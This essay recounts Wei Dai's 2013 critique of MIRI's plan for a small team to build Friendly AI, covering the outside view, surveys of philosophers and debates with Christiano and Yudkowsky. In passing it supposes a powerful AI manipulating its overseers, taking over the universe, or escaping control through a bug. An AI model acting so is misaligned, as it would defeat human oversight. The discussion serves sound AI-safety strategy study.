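# Wei Dai's 2013 critique of MIRI's plan for a small team to build Friendly AI

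## What did MIRI plan, and what did Wei Dai object to?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that studies how to keep very capable artificial intelligence (AI) from harming people. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and changed its name in early 2013. MIRI (2014) wrote that it was founded on the premise that creating smarter-than-human AI with a positive impact might be "a particularly efficient way to do as much good as possible". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and best-known researcher, used the term Friendly AI (FAI) for a very powerful AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity. An unfriendly AI (UFAI) is one whose goals are not good for humanity, even if its makers meant no harm.

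In the last stage of MIRI's plan, a small, carefully chosen group would design and build the first Friendly AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, criticised this stage in August 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site used by the institute's staff and supporters. His post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), argued that such a group could not justifiably become confident that its philosophical assumptions were right.

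Much of the plan's urgency came from the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, took from the British mathematician I. J. Good. The idea is that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the machines far surpassed human intelligence. If this happens fast, the goals of the first such system may determine the future, with no second chance to write them.

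### The small team

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, laid out the plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012). He wrote that a key part of the strategy was to build toward hosting an FAI development team at the institute. He did not think this was obviously the right route to a good outcome. He argued for starting anyway because, even if nobody ever formed the team, the preparations would make the institute better run and bring very able people into work on AI risk.

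Muehlhauser wanted people with mathematical ability at about the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, since they would have to invent a lot of new mathematics. They had to be trustworthy, because most of the work would concern AI architecture and would become more dangerous if it reached people who cared less about safety. A hedge fund or Google must not be able to hire them away with what they knew. They also had to be altruistic and determined, and unusually rational, partly "to avoid philosophical confusions". Muehlhauser suspected that the number of people on Earth who met every condition was close to zero, so the institute would have to train some itself. It would find people with mathematical talent, train them in rationality and AI risk, keep those who became committed, and try out the best candidates for three months.

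Dai was already uneasy in a comment under that post, where he observed that the plan seemed to involve one philosophy-minded member like Yudkowsky working with mathematicians. This raised the question of who would catch that person's mistakes. Dai thought the institute should not build the team if it could not recruit a second such person. He also wanted recruits with "a strong suspicion that flaws lurk in every idea".

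By April 2013, MIRI had decided to put less effort into outreach and concentrate on research into the mathematics of Friendly AI (*MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI 2013). It divided the open problems into "math problems", which researchers could already state precisely, and "philosophy problems", which were too confusing for anyone to state precisely. Its example of a philosophy problem was how to extrapolate human values, or work out what people would want if they knew and understood more. MIRI hoped that all the philosophy problems would eventually become math problems, as had happened with Claude Shannon's work on information and Andrey Kolmogorov's on complexity. For 2013 it gave philosophy a lower priority, partly because good philosophical research was hard to buy. Dai objected to the expectation that a team could one day answer the philosophical questions and know that it had answered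 them correctly.

### Who would build it?

MIRI's leaders disagreed about whether MIRI should build Friendly AI itself. In a footnote to MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser explained that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI, and that he was less confident this was best. They compromised when they revised the institute's bylaws in early 2013. The new mission statement listed research, public awareness and advice, and said that MIRI would "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped this would not be necessary. Later, in a comment on Dai's older post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), he wrote that the chances of a non-profit building Friendly AI before the whole world built artificial general intelligence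 (AGI, a machine with the general abilities of a person) looked "pretty slim" to him, and that MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere.

The fullest record of the disagreement comes from a conversation on 27 October 2013, about two months after Dai's post. MIRI (2014) published a summary that all the participants had approved. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for the institute. The other participants were Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it".

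He then added that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it did need a project that was, from the start, far more concerned with safety than any he could see in AI at the time. He had little hope of approaching an AGI project thirty years later and handing over results that would make its system safe. Even under this looser plan, a careful group somewhere still has to design the system from the ground up, and Dai's argument applies to that group wherever it is. Muehlhauser's reasons for favouring technical work were more varied and depended less on MIRI ever building anything.

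Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had picked and trained. He thought it needed a "de-centralized, diverse community of super brilliant academics", on the scale of string theory. Yudkowsky replied that he would like this much better if he could imagine a world in which everyone knew how to build an FAI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. He estimated that about 10 percent of the work was getting the AI's goals right and 90 percent was building the rest of the system so rigorously that the goals survived self-improvement. Openness was a problem because of that 90 percent. Muehlhauser said that people could use FAI knowledge to build AGI, "and somebody will do that".

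They also disagreed about the philosophy. Karnofsky agreed that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems but wanted to wait until better AI tools could help. Yudkowsky doubted there would be time, and he distrusted schemes that kept humans in the loop to avoid the basic questions, because he expected a powerful AI to manipulate the humans. Steinhardt and Amodei rejected some of Yudkowsky's assumptions. For example, they found it implausible that a capable AI would fill the universe with smiling faces because its designers had mistaken its pursuit of smiles for a pursuit of happiness.

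### Would the team be sane enough?

Dai's 2012 post starts from an argument he accepted in part. The argument is that even if trying to build an FAI on Yudkowsky's lines looks likely, on present evidence, to raise the risk of a UFAI, that estimate might be wrong, so it makes sense to investigate properly before deciding whether to go ahead or give up. Dai understood this to be the usual view inside the institute, except perhaps for Yudkowsky. He worried that even the investigation is risky if the investigators are not fully rational. They may overrate their own ability and therefore the safety of the design. After years of building up theory, they may be unwilling to write it off, or may have grown attached to their standing as FAI researchers. And if the group decides to stop, some members may disagree, leave, and start their own AGI project with what they have learned.

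Commenters proposed remedies drawn from other fields. One cited NASA software, where testers had a half-adversarial relationship with the programmers, and another cited cryptography, where dozens of teams submit designs and attack each other's. Dai replied to Muehlhauser in September 2013 that all the reasonable ideas so far would at least double the resources needed and further slow the careful team relative to people who did not care about friendliness at all.

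Steinhardt raised a similar concern in the October conversation. He told Yudkowsky that he seemed to judge other people's ability at FAI by how far they agreed with things Yudkowsky himself saw as "completely obvious and settled". Yudkowsky said he could understand how it would look that way from the outside, but that it did not look that way from the inside. Both statements may well be true. This is roughly Dai's problem, because a team with unusually good judgement and a team that is merely sure of itself would describe themselves in the same way.

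Dai opened the 2013 post by quoting a more hopeful view from Carl Shulman, a researcher on MIRI's staff. Shulman expected that, if everything else about the project were as good as it could be, the team would "adopt very high standards of proof" and recognise its own limits and biases. He said a main purpose of keeping the team small was so that it could actually stop and abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire".

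### The outside view

Dai's reply to Shulman uses the distinction between the inside view and the outside view, which comes from the psychology of forecasting. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* illustrates it with an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, estimating how long a team will take to design an academic curriculum. A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the details of the project, such as what the curriculum has to contain, who the designers are and how they work. The outside view ignores those details and uses how long earlier teams took to design similar curricula. Those earlier teams are the reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar.

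The two methods can give very different answers. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* cites a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished such work in the past, they said one day before the deadline, which matched the actual result. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2013 report that planners who know a project in detail are often more optimistic and less accurate than experienced outsiders who know only how similar projects went.

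The method's weak point is the choice of reference class. A self-improving AI might be grouped with the invention of agriculture, the evolution of human intelligence, or failed doomsday predictions, and each choice yields a different forecast. Yudkowsky called the resulting stalemate "reference class tennis". He had long wanted to limit the method's use. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and that a mere analogy with the past does not count.

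### The argument of 2013

Dai wrote his post as a challenge, much of it in questions. As a chain of steps it runs as follows.

1. An FAI design involves many philosophical assumptions, some explicit and some implicit.
2. Many of these may become permanent, as governing principles of the world the AI goes on to shape. They will be the last word on their subjects whether anyone likes it or not.
3. Philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction, but they have fully solved virtually no significant problem, in the sense of agreeing that some idea can be the last word on it.
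4. By Yudkowsky's own criterion, the outside view beats the inside view on problems "drawn from a barrel of causally similar problems", where people are over-optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common. The philosophical problems in an FAI design appear to fit.
5. So a future FAI team is very unlikely to have complete and fully correct solutions to a diverse range of philosophical problems.
6. It therefore cannot reach Shulman's "very high standards of proof" about the safety of its design.
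7. If one can foresee this now, there is little point in aiming for the attempt.

The implicit assumptions in step 1 matter as much as the explicit ones. An AI that acts in the world will treat some beings as persons and others not, even if its designers never addressed the question. The best support for step 2 comes from Yudkowsky, who explained in October why he feared errors in an AI's values more than errors in its beliefs. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so "reality bites back" and the parts of the AI that still work can detect the error. But if a tenth of the AI's values are wrong, it may never detect the error, even though the other nine tenths are right.

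Step 5 is very demanding. A team might succeed with incomplete but adequate answers, or with a design that leaves the hard questions open for later, in which case philosophy's poor record would matter less. Dai based the step on Shulman's standard and on the permanence in step 2, so anyone who thinks the assumptions can stay open to revision has grounds to reject the argument.

Step 7 leaves out part of Dai's objection. If Shulman is right about the team's discipline, the team will stop when it sees that it cannot show its design to be safe. The project will then have achieved nothing, apart from whatever it has done to bring AGI closer. If Shulman is wrong, the team will go ahead. In the comments, Dai said he feared the second outcome. His fear about the philosophical problems was "that you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly". He did not mind Yudkowsky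 failing to solve one and wasting donors' money, except that the work might also shorten the time until AGI.

Dai had not always thought the outside view was relevant. Earlier LessWrong debates about it mostly concerned whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Dai held that no outside view could rule one out, and that even a small probability justified much more preparation than anyone was making. Launching an FAI reverses the burden of proof, because a small chance of having the philosophy right does not justify switching it on.

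Dai then turned to two recent passages on forecasting by MIRI's own people, which he found "unobjectionable". The first, Yudkowsky's sentence about the barrel, probably comes from *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, which has a section on the outside view and uses the same image. Dai asked whether anyone wanted to argue that the criterion was wrong or did not apply. Yudkowsky later answered that he did not see other philosophers as being in his reference class at all. The second passage is from Muehlhauser's (2013) *Model combination and adjustment*, posted on 17 July, a few weeks before Dai's critique. Muehlhauser advised using several reference classes, each weighted by its relevance, because a forecast that rests on only one is fragile. He thought one could sometimes then adjust the result with an inside view.

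This advice was harder to apply, and Dai asked his readers for help. He asked which reference classes to use besides past attempts to solve philosophical problems, and what inside-view adjustments a future FAI team could make to justifiably overcome the conclusion that it is very unlikely to have the right answers.

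## Does the history of philosophy show that the team could not be confident?

Dai's premise was that philosophers have fully solved virtually no significant problem. In the comments on *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, one reader called this a selection effect, because people stop calling a problem philosophy once they solve it. The problem passes to a science, or, if the solution was to explain it away, people come to see the old belief as superstition. If so, the problems still called philosophy will look unsolved however well philosophers have done.

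Someone replied with a passage from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had considered the same objection. Chalmers accepted that a poll on today's big questions could mislead in this way, so he proposed starting from the questions people thought important in the past. One would ask the philosophers, mathematicians and scientists of 1611, 1711, 1811 and 1911 for their big questions and their answers, then see how far each field had since come to agree. He predicted much less convergence in philosophy, but this is untested because no such polls were taken at the time.

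The available evidence comes from a later paper, Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). By then mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900, and had partly solved seven more. Philosophers had not universally agreed on an answer to any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The comparison is rough, since Russell was writing an introduction and Hilbert a research programme, but the gap is wide. To address the selection effect, Chalmers suggested starting the count in 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy. Psychology, logic, linguistics and economics separated later, but he thought they had settled only a small fraction of the big questions of those dates. Psychology, for instance, has done little to settle how the mind relates to the body.

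Dai answered that the problems that had left philosophy were the easier ones, generally those where people could verify a proposed solution by checking a proof or running an experiment. The problems in an FAI design did not seem to him to be of that kind, so he saw no obvious reason to include the problems that had left philosophy in the reference class, though he said he should think about it more. Someone replied that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy. Dai then asked for examples of progress within philosophy that had mattered to later science. A commenter pointed to Galileo, Descartes and Newton, who thought of their own work as philosophy.

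The commenters have a point about foresight, but Dai's argument is about what the team can know when it decides whether to launch. The team can use any test for a problem that someone has found by then, but the success of Newtonian physics doesn't help with problems that still have no test. MIRI hoped to turn its philosophy problems into math problems, which was a bet that tests would be found. According to Chalmers, the usual obstacle is that a formal result bears on a philosophical question only with a further premise linking the two, and opponents can usually deny that premise without giving up much. A team might prove a theorem about some formal definition of "what people would want if they knew more", but it would still have to judge whether the definition captured what anyone meant.

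### What philosophers believe

The passage from Chalmers relied on the first of two large polls of professional philosophers, the PhilPapers Survey of 2009. Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, to answer thirty multiple-choice questions, and 931 (47 percent) did (*What Do Philosophers Believe?*, 2013). Non-sceptical realism about the external world was the only view that more than 80 percent accepted or leaned towards. On 23 of the thirty questions, the leading answer had less than 60 percent.

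Bourget and Chalmers ran the survey again in October and November 2020, with 100 questions and a broader target group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. Several questions resemble choices that an FAI's designers might have to make, knowingly or not.

| Question in 2020 | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Is moral realism true? | yes 62%, no 26% |
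| Which theory of ethics is right? | virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What makes a life go well? | a list of objective goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, pleasure or experience 13% |
| What makes someone the same person over time? | psychology 44%, biology 19%, some further fact 15% |
| Would you survive if a digital emulation replaced your brain? | no 54%, yes 28% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | yes 39%, no 27% |
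| Newcomb's problem | take two boxes 39%, take one box 31% |

Respondents could endorse more than one answer to some questions, and the rest gave other replies, such as that the question was unclear.

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has already decided what to put in a closed box. It put in a million dollars if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Decision theory was a central part of MIRI's research, and the theories that Yudkowsky and Dai had each developed recommend taking only the closed box. Among the decision theory specialists who picked a side in 2009, 70 percent took both boxes, as did 59 percent of the non-specialists. The specialists may well be wrong, but MIRI could not appeal to expert agreement on one of the subjects it had studied most.

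Opinion moved little between the two surveys. In comparable departments, the largest swing towards or away from any answer was 7.5 percentage points, and among people who took part both times, most swings were under two points. Even one of philosophy's better successes looks less secure than one might expect. Chalmers says philosophers have settled some smaller matters, including that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, a definition Edmund Gettier attacked with counterexamples in 1963. In 2020, 24 percent of those who answered the question still favoured that definition, though some may have read the survey's short label for it loosely.

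The surveys are limited because they lean heavily towards the English-speaking analytic tradition and cover questions that philosophers still argue about. In 2020, 42 percent of the philosophers surveyed said their subject had made a lot of progress, 47 percent said a little, and only 4 percent said none. Dai had conceded that philosophy makes progress, but his argument rested on its lack of settled answers. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) still finds no convergence, despite long growth in philosophers' output and their embrace of a scientific model of inquiry. It adds that philosophers are highly suspicious of taking other experts' findings for granted, which makes it hard to combine small results into answers to the big questions.

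### Can one person be right while the others disagree?

When philosophers give incompatible answers, the split limits how reliable they can be on average, even though one of the answers may be correct. In the 2009 survey, 26 percent favoured deontology, 24 percent consequentialism, 18 percent virtue ethics and 32 percent gave some other reply. Whichever group was right, at least two thirds of the respondents were outside it. So someone who knows only that they are an able philosopher with a considered view on ethics has no good reason to be 90 percent sure of that view.

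In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you remember the family piano being in the living room, but your sister, whom you know to be intelligent, remembers it in the den. Her disagreement gives you a good reason to think you are wrong. Chalmers denies that disagreement always undermines knowledge. He holds that he would still know he is conscious however many colleagues denied that consciousness exists. In his view, a community that disagrees cannot be said to know the answer collectively, but one of its members may know it.

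Before launching an FAI, though, the team must be able to tell a philosopher who knows the answer from equally confident people who are mistaken, even if its own philosopher does know. That takes evidence besides the person's confidence, such as a better record or a better method. Some epistemologists also hold that disagreement should trouble you only if you have reason to regard the other side as your equals on the question. Yudkowsky took roughly this position about academic philosophers.

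### Answers that fit on a page

Yudkowsky began by asking Dai whether he agreed that "hard" philosophical problems are not hard in the way that predicting a protein's structure is. He expected the real answers to "fit on a page or less, once all confusion is dispelled". He thought this might be a key point of disagreement between them.

The idea comes from how Yudkowsky thought one should do philosophy. In *Dissolving the Question*, he complained that philosophers who hear the question "Do we have free will?" try to answer it by collecting arguments on each side and concluding yes or no. He wanted to continue until no question was left, "not even the feeling of a question". The model case is the puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. As a student explained in *My summary of Eliezer's position on free will*, two people who argue about this probably agree on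 what a microphone in the forest would record, so their disagreement is about the word "sound".

Dai replied that the length of an answer has little to do with how hard the problem is. He gave the example of P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The problem is hard even though its answer is a single bit, yes or no. If "answer" was meant to include the reasons for believing it, Dai did not think the answer to a hard philosophical problem would fit on a page. He did not think anyone knew how to justify a philosophical answer the way a proof would justify an answer to P versus NP. He thought people could only gain confidence very slowly, by trying and failing to find flaws in an idea or to find a better one.

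Dai's argument is stronger. Yudkowsky's comparison works against him, because biologists can measure a protein's structure and compare it with the prediction, so they know when they have succeeded. Checking whether the question has disappeared is a much weaker test, since a person who has settled on a wrong answer may also stop feeling puzzled. Yudkowsky's view does give a reason to discount the long record of failure. If a problem rests on a confusion, centuries of work by confused people are poor evidence about how long a clear-headed person would need. That is a reason to attempt the problem, but it doesn't answer Dai's question about how anyone would know they had solved it.

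Another commenter thought it mattered little what philosophers would call "solved". The commenter saw the real problem as philosophers missing or ignoring available insights more than mathematicians do, and thought that major parts of free will and truth were resolved, though subtle confusions remained. Someone replied that "solved" should have a high bar because the ultimate question was whether an FAI design was safe.

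### Who belongs in the reference class?

In a private message, Yudkowsky had implied that he had found the true answers to the problems of free will, the falling tree and the nature of truth. Dai accepted his answer to the falling tree problem, noting that it appeared to be the standard one in philosophy, where the problem had a reputation for being unusually simple. He had strong reservations about the other two answers, and could not see how Yudkowsky could be so confident given the history of philosophy.

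Yudkowsky said he was inclined to shrug at the failures of people who took completely different approaches. Philosophers who could not agree on free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures". His one example of a peer was Gary Drescher, an AI researcher who had solved free will in the same way he had. Yudkowsky imagined learning that Drescher had spent decades on a "nonperson predicate", a test to show that a computation is definitely not a person, using the methods he himself meant to use. He said this would make him nervous, even though it was a single case and he intended to surpass Drescher. So Yudkowsky accepted the outside view in principle, but he and Dai disagreed about whose failures counted as evidence.

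A difference in method is a fair reason to leave someone out of a reference class if there is evidence that the new method gets more answers right. On the one solution Dai granted him, Yudkowsky had reached the same answer as the philosophers. He might also belong to a less flattering class, people who bring a new method to philosophy. Chalmers reviews many such methods from the past century, including formal logic, the analysis of language and experiments on philosophical judgement. He credits all of them with new insights but doesn't think any has led to recent agreement on a big question. He adds that a group such as the logical empiricists may have converged on the truth among themselves, but the wider community did not follow. A small team that shared a new method and agreed that it worked would look much the same to outsiders.

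Dai asked whether the other people who had solved the falling tree problem counted as peers, and whether he did, since he had independently come up with some of the same ideas in decision theory. He also asked whether Yudkowsky would become less confident if Drescher disagreed with several of his views. Dai thought that explaining free will depended on explaining what a decision is, and that the notion of "decisions as logical facts" in his and Yudkowsky's theories was only a step in the right direction. When he and Drescher had last discussed it, Drescher was not highly confident in that approach either and was still looking for alternatives.

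Dai also said that none of the people who first came up with utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory or Solomonoff induction had noticed the problems that others later found in their ideas.

Under Bayesian decision theory, an agent should assign each possible outcome a probability and a value, then choose the act with the highest expected value. Newcomb's problem exposed a gap in this rule, because the recommended act depends on whether the agent treats its choice as evidence of what the predictor did or only as a cause of what happens next, and the rule does not settle which is right.

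Solomonoff induction, an idealized mathematical method of prediction from the 1960s, weights every computable explanation of the data, giving more weight to those that a shorter program can express. The method is uncomputable, so it cannot properly represent a world that contains a reasoner like itself, and it can never assign any probability to the world containing an uncomputable process.

These two cases are better evidence for Dai than the surveys are, because they do not depend on what academic philosophers think. Both theories are precise, people at MIRI admired them, and a comment that another reader had linked to offered them as examples of philosophical success. Dai saw them as ideas that had looked very good but turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. If the FAI team's ideas were of the same quality, he did not know how the team could become confident that they were complete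 and correct. One can reply that finding the flaws was progress, but it took time. Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, fifteen years after Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known axioms, and a team racing to build the first powerful AI might not have fifteen years.

### Failure and false confidence

This is why Dai feared false confidence more than failure. Shulman expected the team to stop if it knew it lacked an answer, but it would not stop for an error it had not noticed.

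Dai thought he had already seen such errors. Yudkowsky often used to say that he had "solved metaethics", the question of what moral claims are and what makes them true. Dai was "totally dissatisfied" with the solution and wrote several posts explaining why. He had also written about flaws he saw in Yudkowsky's arguments on utilitarianism and personal identity. Dai may have been wrong about all three. Still, he and Yudkowsky shared most of their assumptions, and if they could not agree on whether a problem was solved, then a feeling of having solved it was weak evidence.

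As an invented example, suppose a design rests on ten independent philosophical assumptions, each 90 percent likely to be right, and any single error is fatal. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If each is 99 percent likely to be right, the chance rises to about 90 percent. To be 99 percent sure of the whole design, the team would need to be about 99.9 percent sure of each assumption.

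Both suppositions may make the estimate too pessimistic. One person's answers probably tend to be right or wrong together, which raises the chance that all ten are right, to at most 90 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. And if the design could survive any one error, ten independent assumptions at 90 percent each would be good enough about 74 percent of the time. Paul Christiano went further and denied that a safe AI had to depend on such answers.

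Good reviewers would help too. If, in the 35 percent case, they caught four out of five flawed designs and never rejected a sound one, about 73 percent of the designs the team launched would be sound. That is a large improvement, but more than one launch in four would still end in disaster.

It also depends on having reviewers who can find philosophical errors. Dai raised this concern in 2012 when he asked who would catch the mistakes of a team's only philosopher. Mathematicians can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but this does not show that the assumptions are true. If the only test of a philosophical idea is that able people keep trying to break it, as with a cipher in cryptography, then a team with one philosopher has barely tested its ideas. A second philosopher would help, but less if the first had picked them for agreeing with him, which is close to what Steinhardt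 suspected Yudkowsky of doing.

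## Did safe AI need philosophical answers, and was there a better strategy?

Dai's argument assumed that the builders of a safe AI would need correct answers to hard philosophical questions. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist affiliated with MIRI, disagreed and thought nobody would have to settle metaethics or decision theory first. In the comments on *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, he suggested building an AI that pursues whatever people would have pursued if they had thought for longer. The AI could also leave its owners in control, so they could make further choices as they learned more.

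Christiano thought the remaining questions were mostly empirical, though hard to test, such as whether people who had thought for longer would agree that the AI had basically followed their wishes. He also argued more generally that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, so it would be odd if all of them required the same impossible step. He asked Dai to name one hard philosophical problem that people had to solve before human-level AI arrived.

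Dai said he could not name a single problem because the answer depended on the design, and he expected each design to have its own hard problems. Christiano's design had at least the problem of what "thought longer" and "remain in control" mean. A powerful AI will inevitably affect which options its owners have and which they choose. If it draws up three plans and lets them pick one, it has already made much of the decision. Dai was not reassured by the word "empirical" either, because which security holes a program contains is also an empirical question, and he saw little reason for optimism there.

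Christiano answered that people can achieve something without being able to define it formally. He added that they have to accept some process of reflection with or without AI. Dai replied that without AI they would have much more time to get it right.

Dai did not name a single problem that no design could avoid, but he could still be right, since each design could have a different one. He would then have to show that every possible design has such a problem, including any that nobody has thought of. Christiano suspected that Dai was generalising from the few designs that people could describe in detail in 2013.

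### Three designs

Dai had discussed those designs a month earlier, in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). He had in mind an AI that would take over the universe and make the best possible use of it. Such an AI would have to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, which he thought depended on ethics, the philosophy of mind and several other fields. It would also need a sound decision theory and epistemology, or it might go on making bad decisions forever.

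In the most direct design, which Dai called normative AI, the builders solve all these problems themselves and program in the solutions. Human philosophers have made slow progress on them, and the builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI will meet until the end of the universe. Dai could list a few, such as how to treat agents that can copy themselves, but he worried about others he hadn't thought of.

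To build a white-box metaphilosophical AI, the builders have to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising design. The builders could start with a weak system, see whether its philosophy improved as they added computing power, and fix errors while it was still too weak to do much harm. Few people had tried to find such an algorithm, so nobody had shown that finding one was beyond human ability, but Dai saw no clear hint of how to proceed.

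One commenter doubted that an algorithm could work out human values, citing the Repugnant Conclusion. Derek Parfit had found that plausible principles favour an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller, happy one. Philosophers looked for a way out because the result struck them as wrong, even though the argument for it was valid. An algorithm would need to react the same way, so its builders would first have to give it the human values they wanted it to work out.

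Christiano's own proposals were examples of what Dai called black-box metaphilosophical AI, which relies on the minds of one or more human philosophers without its builders needing to understand how philosophers do their work. Dai worried mainly that such an AI would be hard to test. He thought it would have to model a person's considered judgements from scratch, and that this would take superhuman ability. A weak version might produce nothing worth testing, while a strong version with a bug might get out of control.

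Christiano thought the system could work with human-level abilities or less. He asked Dai to imagine being the AI himself, working for a superintelligent alien with very different values. Dai agreed that he could probably serve the alien well enough by avoiding anything it would find terrible and leaving it in control of its resources. But if the alien came to trust him and made him smarter than itself, Dai argued, he might one day decide that his model of its values was as good as asking it, and be disastrously wrong. The alien could have learned little about this risk from his earlier good behaviour.

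Christiano replied that nobody has to make the AI much smarter in one step. A slightly weaker version would probably notice the danger before any version was able to cause it, and could warn the aliens. This is a good answer for flaws that an AI can recognise and explain, but it works less well for philosophical errors that the AI and its overseers share, since neither would notice them.

Another commenter proposed emulating a team of philosophers on a computer and giving the AI the goal of protecting the team and acting on its eventual conclusions. People could test the emulations beforehand without any AI. Dai had also once suggested waiting for brain emulation, but he had since come to think that engineers would probably build brain-inspired AGI or crude emulations before they could build accurate ones.

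Dai said he would be very reluctant to give any black-box design superhuman abilities unless a race or something similar forced him to. Christiano agreed in part. With no time pressure, he would not use AI, and would have unaided people think about philosophy and strategy, perhaps for a very long time. He saw the black-box design as something like cognitive enhancement, and expected that people would still have to solve the other problems eventually. He was therefore postponing the philosophy, and whether that was acceptable depended on what everyone else was doing.

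### Careful and careless developers

Dai wrote his critique mainly for Yudkowsky, so he assumed that an intelligence explosion would come easily. With Christiano he also considered a slower one, and in that case he expected the main danger to be value drift. By this he meant a change in the values of humanity as a whole, which could happen even if no individual changed their mind.

Some people think their values are easy to hand over to an AI, such as those who want to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Others care mostly about short-term rewards such as academic fame. Both groups can deploy each new AI immediately, while people with complicated values have to wait until they know how to control it. Dai expected AI to advance in spurts, with each new architecture needing new safety work, so those who waited would fall behind again each time. They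 might keep everything they owned on Earth, but most new wealth would go to others.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that careful and careless developers start with equal wealth, that wealth doubles every month, and that safety work on each new architecture delays the careful group's growth by one month. After five architectures, the careless group is 32 times as rich, and the careful group has about 3 percent of the total. If each delay lasts only three days, the careful group still has about 41 percent. So the argument depends heavily on how long the safety work takes. Christiano wanted safe systems nearly as efficient as unsafe ones, and said he would count a large loss of efficiency as a failure.

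Dai thought only a singleton, a single decision-maker able to prevent rivals from challenging it, could stop this kind of drift, and he doubted humanity would build one in time. Christiano saw value drift and singletons as mostly separate matters. He conceded that a singleton could help by blocking a dangerous technology, but said it could also have helped with dangerous biology or the early development of explosives. He considered this "a very far cry" from showing that nothing else would work.

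Christiano was right that Dai had not shown this. A rule that made all the leading developers wait would remove much of the careless group's advantage, and it would not require a world government if only a few countries could build the systems. But the rule would itself require a lot of coordination, and Dai was generally pessimistic about coordination.

To pin down the disagreement, Christiano described an intervention that sped up the start of serious safety work twice as much as it sped up the arrival of AI. He tentatively considered this good, and thought a ratio of ten would be clearly good. He had once thought a ratio of 1.1 was enough, but Shulman persuaded him to raise the cutoff. He understood Dai to be saying that the intervention would be bad at any ratio.

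Suppose AI is due in thirty years and serious safety work will start in twenty. If the intervention brings AI forward by one year and safety work by two, people get eleven years of safety work instead of ten. That helps if the extra year is useful. If the problem takes a century to solve, or if most of the work can't be done until the AI's architecture is known, the extra year adds little and the world has lost a year it could have used for something else. Dai did not give a ratio. He asked Christiano to describe a future in which people like them kept a large share of the universe just by starting safety work sooner.

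Christiano and Dai returned to this in a later exchange, after neural networks had begun to produce impressive results. Christiano now said that an AI only had to want to defer to people's views on philosophy and understand roughly how they wished to reflect. Dai answered with a story in which your AI receives a proposal from a trading partner to merge their two systems. Your AI finds no obvious flaw, but it is not sure that you would call the terms fair after long reflection. Every second you spend on the question weakens your bargaining position. The AI also warns you not to read the arguments yourself, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might manipulate you.

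Christiano liked the example and said he had not thought about bargaining in this way, though he still did not expect the loss to be large. He argued that if the AI could learn to answer such questions well enough, people could teach it during training, when there was no hurry. If it could not, he did not see how any other design would avoid the problem. He regarded controlling an AI and getting philosophy right as separate problems, and thought solving the first was worthwhile even without solving the second. That seems correct, but it concedes much of Dai's point, because people who control their AIs perfectly can still use them to carry out a philosophical mistake.

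### What was the mathematics for?

One commenter on the 2013 critique did not reply at first because discussing the problem seemed unlikely to help. The commenter thought MIRI would have to try several strategies and see which looked promising. Its work at the time, making mathematical progress and getting academics interested in it, could lead to a small team or a large academic field. MIRI could also train safety experts to join many different AI projects, or others could push for regulation.

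Dai thought the mathematics was preparation for the small team. It enlarged the pool of people MIRI could hire and gave academics the problems that Yudkowsky considered safe. If the small team was a bad idea, succeeding at this preparation would not help. He did not trust a large academic field either, because careless people would use its results before the safety work was finished. Training experts and pushing for regulation sounded good to him, and he wanted MIRI to move resources to those efforts. MIRI eventually made policy and communications its top focus (MIRI, 2024).

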